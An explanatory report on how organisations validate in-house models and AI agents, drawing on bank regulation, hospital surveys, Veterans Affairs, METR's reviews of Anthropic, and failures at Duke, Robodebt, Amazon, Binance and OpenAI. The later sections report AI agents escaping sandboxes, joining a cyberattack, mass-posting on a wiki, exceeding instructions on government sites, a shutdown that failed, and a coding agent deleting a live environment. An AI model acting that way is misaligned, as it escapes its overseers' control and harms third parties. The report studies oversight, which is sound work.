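The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the reform. The estimate for an existing loan didn't suddenly fall when the loan moved to the new approach, so the underestimates don't necessarily mean that anybody falsified a number. Behn and colleagues compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Lending staff who know which inputs lower the estimate may, for instance, find borrowers who look safer on those inputs than they are.

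In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied large loans that several banks make jointly. Each bank estimates the risk of the same borrower, so differences in their customers can't explain why the estimates differ. Banks with less capital tended to estimate the risk as lower. Behn and colleagues count this among three studies that confirm their findings in other settings.

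The comparison with the German banks fits an organisation whose own assessment determines its legal duties or costs better than it fits a hospital. A hospital that builds a triage agent gains nothing directly when the agent underestimates a patient's urgency, and a nurse will sometimes see the mistake within the hour. An AI company that judges under its own framework whether an internal model is dangerous is in a position quite like the bank's, as is a builder that decides whether its system qualifies for the EU AI Act's low-risk exception. Both face less outside checking than the German banks, which erred in their own favour even though a regulator had approved their models and could compare the estimates with real defaults.

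### Validators who work for the bank

American bank supervisors have long expected the people who validate a bank's models to have some independence from the people who build them. In their 2011 guidance, they called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in it and have enough authority to get it changed. The validators could be bank employees, and developers could do some of the testing if someone independent reviewed their work.

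The validators' main jobs were to examine the model's design and assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. A hospital could copy most of this without a new law. For example, someone from another department could write the triage agent's test cases and have the power to postpone its launch.

In-house validation is better at catching mistakes than at overcoming the interests that validators and developers share. A colleague who didn't write the code may well notice that a model was tested on the wrong patients, but may find it harder to insist on a correction that costs their employer a great deal of money. Insisting is easier when an outside supervisor can ask to see the validator's report.

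The supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change on behalf of three agencies in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version still emphasises independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but it calls for banks to match their checks to each model's importance and risk. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

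The guidance is also not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they will still object when poor management of models contributes to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

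The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC bulletin describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not an agent that the same bank builds to shortlist job applicants.

There is a sensible reason for leaving agents out. A validator can compare ten thousand predicted defaults with ten thousand outcomes but has no equally simple check for an agent, so rules designed for prediction models might produce a lot of paperwork about agents and little safety. Banks still can't ignore the problem. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote under which banks' existing risk management should guide the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

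That still leaves each bank to decide what independent validation of an agent should involve. The agencies said in April they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and agents.

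## Surveys, inspections and outside reviews of in-house AI

Most of what outsiders know about how American hospitals test their models comes from surveys, because no regulator routinely asks to see that testing. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can ask to see how a bank tested its models.

### What hospitals report about their own testing

Nong and colleagues (2025) published a survey study of American hospitals in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of the hospitals that used them, 92% did so to predict how inpatients would fare, which was the most common use.

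Of the hospitals with such models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data. The rest relied on someone else's evidence of accuracy or had none. Only 44% had tested their models for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some groups of patients.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 54% of the hospitals had developed models in-house. Nearly four in five used models from their record software supplier, and 59% used models from other companies.

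Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test their models. A hospital that can build a model probably employs people who know how to test one. But the same money pays for building and testing, so the finding doesn't show that building a model makes a hospital more careful. It also offers little reassurance about a poorer hospital that builds an agent on a drag-and-drop platform without hiring anyone new.

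Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong and colleagues suspect that staff wrongly think of administrative tools as low-risk. For example, a clinic might double-book patients predicted to miss their appointments. If the prediction is wrong, those patients wait longer for care.

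A hospital can report in a survey that it tests its AI after doing very little testing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* based its measure of local testing on hospitals' own reports of what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. It counted a hospital as doing each kind of evaluation if the hospital did so for most or all of its models. A hospital that ran a six-month silent trial could give the same answer as one that looked at a week of scores. A hospital could also test its purchased models thoroughly, skip the one it had built itself and still count as testing most of its models.

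According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their record system by 2024, and generative AI has spread even further. Hospitals use generative AI to write notes from recordings of appointments or summarise patients' charts, for example. The questions about local testing covered predictive AI, so the answers show little about how hospitals check chat tools and agents, which are harder to test.

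Few hospitals have published anything as detailed as Stanford's error counts for ChatEHR. Inspectors sometimes supply the missing information, because they can ask questions that a hospital has not answered publicly.

### Belgian inspectors visit eight hospitals

European hospitals that build device software must meet the conditions of Article 5(5), but they need no outside approval before they start. To check whether hospitals were following these rules, Belgium's medicines and devices agency, FAGG, chose eight at random: two university hospitals, four large or medium-sized hospitals and two smaller ones. FAGG's *Thema-actie in-house software* (2023) describes what inspectors learned when they met the people in charge of software at each one.

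Three of the eight hospitals developed software. Most of it handled administration, billing, archiving or internal communication, none of which makes software a medical device. One hospital had built a medical device, a module in its patient record system that gave each intensive care patient a risk class based on the record and current vital signs.

The inspectors concluded that the hospitals knew little or nothing about the rules for in-house devices and took too little account of them. The hospitals also had little expertise in judging whether software was a medical device. The second finding is more worrying, because a hospital that doesn't recognise its software as a device won't look up the conditions for making one.

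Belgian hospitals must notify FAGG when they make in-house devices, and they lose the exemption if they don't meet its conditions. A hospital whose software team hasn't heard of the rule could therefore be breaking the law, even if its tool is useful and accurate.

The evidence is limited, though. Five of the eight hospitals built no software, so it hardly matters whether they knew the rules for building it. FAGG does not state whether the hospital with the intensive care module had met the conditions. Eight hospitals are also too few to estimate how common in-house devices are. With one found in eight, the true share among Belgian hospitals could be anywhere from below 1% to slightly above 50%. The inspectors may also have missed devices, since a software manager might not know about a model that a doctor built for her own department.

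The visits took place before hospitals could easily build agents on commercial language models. Even then, hospitals told the inspectors they were interested in developing more software, and FAGG said it would have to include the subject in future inspection plans.

### The chat tool at Veterans Affairs

An American inspection examined a single organisation in more depth, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. The VA built a general-purpose chat tool called VA GPT and also gives staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff can paste in a patient's information with an instruction (a prompt) and get back a draft note or a summary.

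The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examines how VA oversaw these tools. An inspector general works inside a government department but is legally independent and has the authority to examine its records. The inspectors interviewed VA's leaders and read its policies, messages and meeting minutes.

They found that VA did not test the prompts that staff used in clinical work. Two employees had created an app for sharing prompts, and 79 of its 135 prompts were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising care. Each shared prompt is in effect a small in-house tool, because it determines what the language model does with a patient's record. The clinicians who wrote the prompts may not have realised they were building tools.

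White House budget office rules require federal agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, test them before launch and monitor them afterwards. VA applied these rules to Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It did not apply them to VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although most of the clinical prompts were for similar work.

VA's AI leaders said they thought of the chat tools as something like a search engine, with each user responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may be false. The inspectors were right, but VA's leaders also had a reason to keep the rules light. The same White House policy told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and one leader took this to mean that VA should "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable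 level". A convenient official tool may also discourage staff from pasting patients' records into public chatbots.

VA had no good way to find out whether the tools caused harm. Staff submit about 180,000 reports of medical errors and near misses to its patient safety system each year. The inspectors searched the system for mentions of AI and found none.

VA could not rule out that the tools had caused errors, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify which notes a chat tool had helped to write. A safety manager might record that a patient got the wrong dose without knowing that the dose came from a faulty summary. VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but nobody had made a formal decision. The centre's AI lead had met only once about AI with the office responsible for digital health.

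The review is much stronger on VA's oversight than on VA GPT's accuracy. The inspectors did not measure the tool's error rate or identify any patient it had harmed. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, but VA's rate could be higher or lower. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, with standardised prompts that reviewers had evaluated. They thought VA's clinicians should have such prompts too.

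The VA Office of Inspector General sent VA an early warning in January 2026, ahead of its full *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the time the review appeared, VA had responded by adding a patient safety representative to its AI assessment group and making plans to record AI-related errors. In its formal reply, VA agreed to write guidance on clinical use of the chat tools, including performance tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. It set a target of April 2027, 15 months after the early warning.

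### How many cases does an agent need?

A performance test for an agent has to be large if it is to rule out even fairly common errors. Suppose a hospital tries its triage agent on a number of past patients and finds no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. It therefore needs enough cases that an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through without a mistake:

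0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The hospital needs 299 cases. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives roughly the highest error rate consistent with the test results.

| Cases tested, with no errors | Error rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the hospital finds one error, it needs 473 cases instead of 299 to support the same claim. With two errors, it needs 628. It also has to choose the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will sometimes pass a bad agent by luck.

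Even a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 case out of 200 has half the error rate the hospital allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 cases right in a row. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 case out of 1,000 has a 74% chance. A hospital that wants to test a good agent fairly should therefore plan for many more than 300 cases and allow a few errors.

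An error rate of 1% may still be too high. In an emergency department with 60,000 patients a year, it would mean 600 wrong decisions a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how often nurses make them without the agent, so the hospital also needs to measure its nurses' error rate.

An agent can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. If 300 test cases include only 15 pregnant women, and the agent gets all 15 right, its error rate for pregnant women could still be as high as 18%. To make the same claim about each group, the hospital would need about 300 cases from that group. For rare but dangerous conditions, it may not have that many and would have to get cases from other hospitals or write artificial ones.

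Somebody also has to decide the correct answer for each case. If the clinicians who do this get 2% of the cases wrong, even a perfect agent will appear to make about six mistakes in 300. Two clinicians can mark each case separately and discuss their disagreements, but this doubles the work.

These figures are based on one answer per case, but an agent takes many steps and can make an error at each one. If it takes 50 independent steps and gets each right 99% of the time, it completes only 61% of its runs without an error. To complete 99% of its runs without an error, it would need to get 99.98% of its steps right, which is about one error in 5,000 steps.

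Testing the steps separately does not reduce the number the hospital has to check. To show with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 5,000 steps wrong, the hospital would have to check about 15,000 steps without finding a mistake, as many as in 300 complete runs. Checking separate steps can still be easier, because a program can check some of them automatically, for example by confirming that the agent ordered a test for the right patient. But a series of reasonable steps can lead to a bad decision, so the hospital also needs to test some complete runs.

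Not every mistaken step harms a patient. An agent may ask an unnecessary question and still propose the right urgency level. The hospital should decide which errors count before the test, because otherwise its staff will be tempted to call inconvenient errors harmless afterwards.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the version of the agent that the hospital tested. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check a case, a test of 300 cases takes 50 hours. A hospital that changed the agent every month and repeated the whole test each time would need 600 hours a year, not counting second opinions on difficult cases.

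Most hospitals won't do that, and they don't always need to. After a small change to the prompt, the team can run the old cases through the new version and have clinicians look only at those where the answer changed. If 290 of the 300 answers are the same, only ten need checking. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team should run each case several times to avoid mistaking this variation for an effect of the change.

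A hospital needs a larger test when it replaces the agent's underlying language model, because the new model may do better on average but fail on some patients whom the old one handled well. It also needs a larger test when it gives the agent a new permission. Evidence that the agent can propose the right blood test is little help in deciding whether it should be allowed to cancel one.

The old cases also become less useful with repeated use. Each time the agent fails one, the team will adjust the instructions until it passes. After a year, a perfect score may show only that the team has fixed those 300 cases. The hospital can avoid this by withholding some cases from the developers and regularly adding recent ones.

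Knowing when to retest an agent is harder if it works with other AI systems. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal agent at an AI company may call on other systems, change code those systems depend on or start training runs that alter how later systems behave. They argue that no single check of the agent's inputs or outputs captures the combined risk. One team could change its own system without realising that this also changes how another team's agent behaves.

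A hospital could start with a triage agent that can only make suggestions. The agent would draft blood test orders for a nurse to approve, and the hospital would record every correction. A busy department would collect 300 cases within days and 3,000 within weeks. These would be real patients in realistic proportions, which is better than a batch of convenient old records. But a nurse who has approved a hundred good suggestions may stop reading them carefully, so someone else should independently check a sample of the orders she approved.

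### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have an even harder validation problem, because they use agents to write code and run experiments for their next models. Some of their internal models are what Kwon and Casper call "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so tests of the customer version may not apply to them.

A few companies have let outsiders examine their internal claims. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has done several of these reviews at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether two Claude models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR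 could see what the public version left out.

Later reviews covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speedup matters for safety because a company that uses AI to build better AI may develop dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded in May that this section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the wording of its questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers. A larger survey would still have collected opinions rather than measurements, and METR's own earlier research had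 shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

In another risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code going into its main codebases and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

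METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. The public sentence did match Anthropic's central estimate, so this fault is milder than that of the German banks, whose estimates were wrong. But readers could not tell from it that the estimate was almost exactly two, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed low catastrophic risks, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

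METR also made an estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

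METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| How METR calculated the acceleration | Result |
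|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

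METR is less certain about the cause, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. He adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

### What voluntary access can establish

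Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

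Anthropic said that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because if rapid progress is part of the danger, an account of which methods speed up research most could make the danger worse. But the evidence that best explains the acceleration is also likely to be what competitors most want, so a company will tend to redact what readers most need in order to check the conclusion.

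Redaction is a serious problem here because the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Another evaluator might have reached a different figure from the same data. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, though they no longer have to trust Anthropic's alone.

METR could compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones only because Anthropic gave it a private report. The comparison embarrassed the company, which is good evidence that METR was willing to criticise its host. Anthropic also deserves some credit for sharing the report.

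METR could not be sure that it had seen everything. Lorica reports that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A reviewer with limited access can spot weak arguments in the documents it receives but may not notice that a document is missing. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. A clean review is therefore much stronger evidence against honest mistakes than against concealment.

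The companies that agree to reviews may also differ from those that refuse, just as the laboratories that volunteered for the cancer gene pilot were probably better than average. California and New York don't require outside assessments, so a company with worse practices can decline them, and a company that has allowed one review can decline the next.

VA could not refuse its inspector general in this way, because the inspectors had legal authority to examine its records. VA answered each recommendation with a date. But the inspectors did not measure how often VA GPT was wrong, while METR spent eleven weeks analysing Anthropic's data. The best arrangement would combine legal authority to examine records with the time and technical skill to understand them. It could also reduce the problem of redaction, because a regulator could read confidential evidence without publishing it.

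Voluntary access can still reveal weaknesses that a company has missed. METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, as it had at Anthropic in March. METR would need OpenAI's permission to check whether the company had closed the gaps.

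## How failures of in-house systems came to light

Outside reviewers can look for faults only if they are invited or have the legal power to do so. But faults can also come to light when customers lose a service, outsiders recheck published figures or an insider talks to a journalist. The failures of five organisations (a university, a government agency and three companies) took very different lengths of time to become public, and the organisations differed greatly in how much they disclosed themselves.

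### Duke and Robodebt ignored years of warnings

In 2006, researchers at Duke University announced that they could use the activity of genes in a patient's tumour to predict which cancer drugs would work. They had built their predictors from laboratory-grown cancer cells whose response to each drug was known. From 2007, Duke used the predictors to choose treatments in three of its own trials, which enrolled 117 patients.

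Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the predictors because doctors there hoped to use them. The published descriptions were too vague, so they worked backwards from the raw data and the reported results to infer what Duke had done. They set out five case studies in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, which a statistics journal published in 2009. Most of the errors were simple. In some lists, the gene names had slipped by one row, so Duke reported different genes from the ones its software had picked. In the data for doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, some samples appeared more than once, and a few were labelled both "sensitive" and "resistant". A predictor with those labels reversed steers patients towards the drug least likely to help them.

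Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside experts to review the method. It restarted them early in 2010, after a favourable review. But Duke had not given the reviewers Baggerly and Coombes's latest criticisms, so the review depended on what Duke chose to hand over. Three years of statistical criticism had not ended the trials. They stopped for good only after *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported in July 2010 that a leading member of the Duke team had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. In 2015 federal research-integrity officials concluded that he had also reported false data.

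A medical student who worked with the Duke team raised similar doubts with the university in 2008, but the public learned of this only in 2015.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used ordinary automation rather than modern AI, but it is relevant here because the government designed the system, ran it and judged for itself whether it worked. From 2015, the government used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. The system spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

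Suppose a student earned A$26,000 working full-time for half the year, and earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other half. Her income averaged A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so the system calculated that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing. The agency then expected her to prove it wrong, perhaps with payslips that were several years old. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, points out that students were especially likely to get wrong results because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

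Many recipients could see the mistake as soon as they opened the letter. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that, in the meantime, an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected the method and several oversight bodies looked into the scheme without stopping it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal against them, so each ruling helped one person and set no precedent. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

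The Robodebt scheme ended only after a case in the Federal Court. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, counts more than 500,000 victims and blames ministers for ignoring the concerns of recipients, public servants and legal experts. The statement is hardly neutral, since those ministers belonged to the rival party. But the commission took evidence from 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents, and its own conclusions were harsh. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner calls income averaging "patently unreliable". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) also reports the finding that the scheme broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

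The government expected the scheme to save a lot of money, so it had a financial reason to accept figures that erred in its favour, as did the German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk. Hospitals usually lack that motive. Yet the failure at Duke, which also had no obvious financial gain at stake, still took years to come to light.

### Amazon and Binance had failures that nobody could miss

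In December 2025 a system used by Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers went down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported the cause about two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China. Kiro is not a purely in-house system, because Amazon also sells it to other companies, but in this case Amazon was its maker, its user and the only organisation in a position to investigate.

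Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for the outage. It attributes the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. This is partly reasonable, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand or with a short script.

An agent's permissions need validating as much as its judgement does. Amazon wrote the tool, set its permissions and employed the engineers, so the failure was Amazon's whether the fault lay in the tool's judgement or its permissions. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the coding tools had the permissions of a human operator, and nobody else had to approve their changes. AWS made such approval compulsory only after this outage and another involving a second coding tool, Amazon Q Developer, which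 suggests that Amazon also thought its checks had been inadequate.

Customers could see that the service was down but not why. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. Without that report, outsiders have to choose between the account given by anonymous sources and the one given by AWS, which sells the tool.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 was even more obvious. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, although the intruders had been inside the company's systems for months. Binance's investigation found that they had misused one of its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026)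 adds that the company had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by the end of October.

It is unclear how much the AI tool mattered, and the thieves might have succeeded without it. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

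Still, this failure differs from a wrong answer, because the tool may have done exactly what Binance designed it to do, but for the wrong people. The accuracy tests that a hospital would run on a triage agent wouldn't reveal this risk, because they measure whether the agent proposes the right urgency level. Someone has to test separately what an intruder could do with the agent's access to patient records.

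Binance disclosed that its internal AI tool was involved within about two weeks of the theft. It could not have hidden the $6.3 billion loss, but it could probably have left out the tool's role, because outsiders had no way to know about it. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, also reports that the company rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. The disclosure is to Binance's credit, but the account is the company's own, and it is less embarrassing for a company to attribute a theft to a sophisticated attacker than to its own carelessness.

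### OpenAI disclosed one incident and kept another quiet

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI model on an information-search task in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The model found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

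Five days later, OpenAI published a technical report and said it had stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) explains why a few questions to a chatbot caused so much concern. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox, and hundreds of them had joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced improved controls in August, but these did not prevent the September escape.

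OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the second pause to 1 October. The company announced the restart later that month, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If it works when needed, that would be a large improvement on two and a half hours.

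In the September escape, the builder found the fault quickly, took far too long to stop it, and told the public within the week. OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident, however. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts.

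Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson replied that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, which did not fully answer the claim that leaders had kept the wiki quiet. In its defence, OpenAI mainly argued that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because another company had been harmed, and the wiki as closer to a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction but points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which has deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

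The 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki may not count as serious under that code, but they were on somebody else's website. An organisation that classifies its own accidents will be tempted to label the awkward ones as research. OpenAI would have had a stronger case if it had explained the distinction before outsiders found the posts.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. The quick report on the September escape was an encouraging early result.

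Outsiders continued to report suspected failures. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It also said that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either report when it announced that it was pausing training of its latest models. The department said it had found no sign of any effect on its website or databases (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI did confirm that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. In one, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

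### Who noticed, and who told the public

| Case | Who or what revealed the fault | How long it lasted | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's cancer predictors | Outside statisticians, and a student at Duke | About three years of trials | The statisticians, then a newsletter |
| Robodebt | People who received debt notices | About four years | Recipients, lawyers and journalists |
| Amazon's coding agent | The outage | 13 hours | Unnamed people, through a newspaper |
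| Binance's AI tool | The theft | Months of intrusion, nearly four hours of withdrawals | Binance |
| OpenAI's September escape | OpenAI's monitoring | Under three hours | OpenAI, after five days |
| OpenAI's wiki posts | OpenAI reportedly knew before outside researchers did | Unclear | The outside researchers |

When a fault stopped something from working, engineers dealt with it in hours. The faults at Duke and in Robodebt lasted for years because the systems kept producing results that looked normal. If a triage agent rated some heart attacks as indigestion, its errors would be more like the faults in Duke's predictors than like Amazon's outage, since patients would still get urgency levels and the laboratory would still receive orders.

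In most of these cases, someone inside the organization knew about the fault. A student knew at Duke, the Australian government had its lawyers' advice, Amazon had an internal report, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki. Better testing would have solved only part of the problem, because people who knew about a fault could not, or did not, get it corrected or disclosed.

In each case, outsiders also had evidence they could check. Baggerly and Coombes had the published data, the Nightingale Collective had an edit history, and half a million Australians had letters they could compare with their payslips. A patient who waits too long in an emergency department because an agent misjudged her has no such evidence and cannot find the other patients it misjudged. Her doctor might well suspect a mistake, but he sees only one case at a time. The pattern may be visible only in the hospital's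 own records, so it is important that staff have somewhere to report their suspicions.

### Where a hospital's report would go

If a purchased device may have contributed to a patient's death, American rules require the hospital to report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the device may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital normally reports only to the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA. This arrangement makes sense when the manufacturer is a separate company that hears from many hospitals.

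When a hospital built the device, its emergency department reports a serious injury to the hospital's own software team. That team must then tell the FDA only if the hospital has a manufacturer's duties. The reporting rules, like the registration rules, exempt licensed practitioners but don't clearly exempt hospitals. A hospital that thinks its agent is not a device is unlikely to consider whether it must report. It can still report voluntarily, but few hospitals would see much to gain.

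A British hospital can report a failure through the Yellow Card scheme, while a hospital elsewhere in Europe has to check its own country's law. Either route helps only if somebody connects the harm with the software, which is hard when the reporting form has no category for AI, as at Veterans Affairs.

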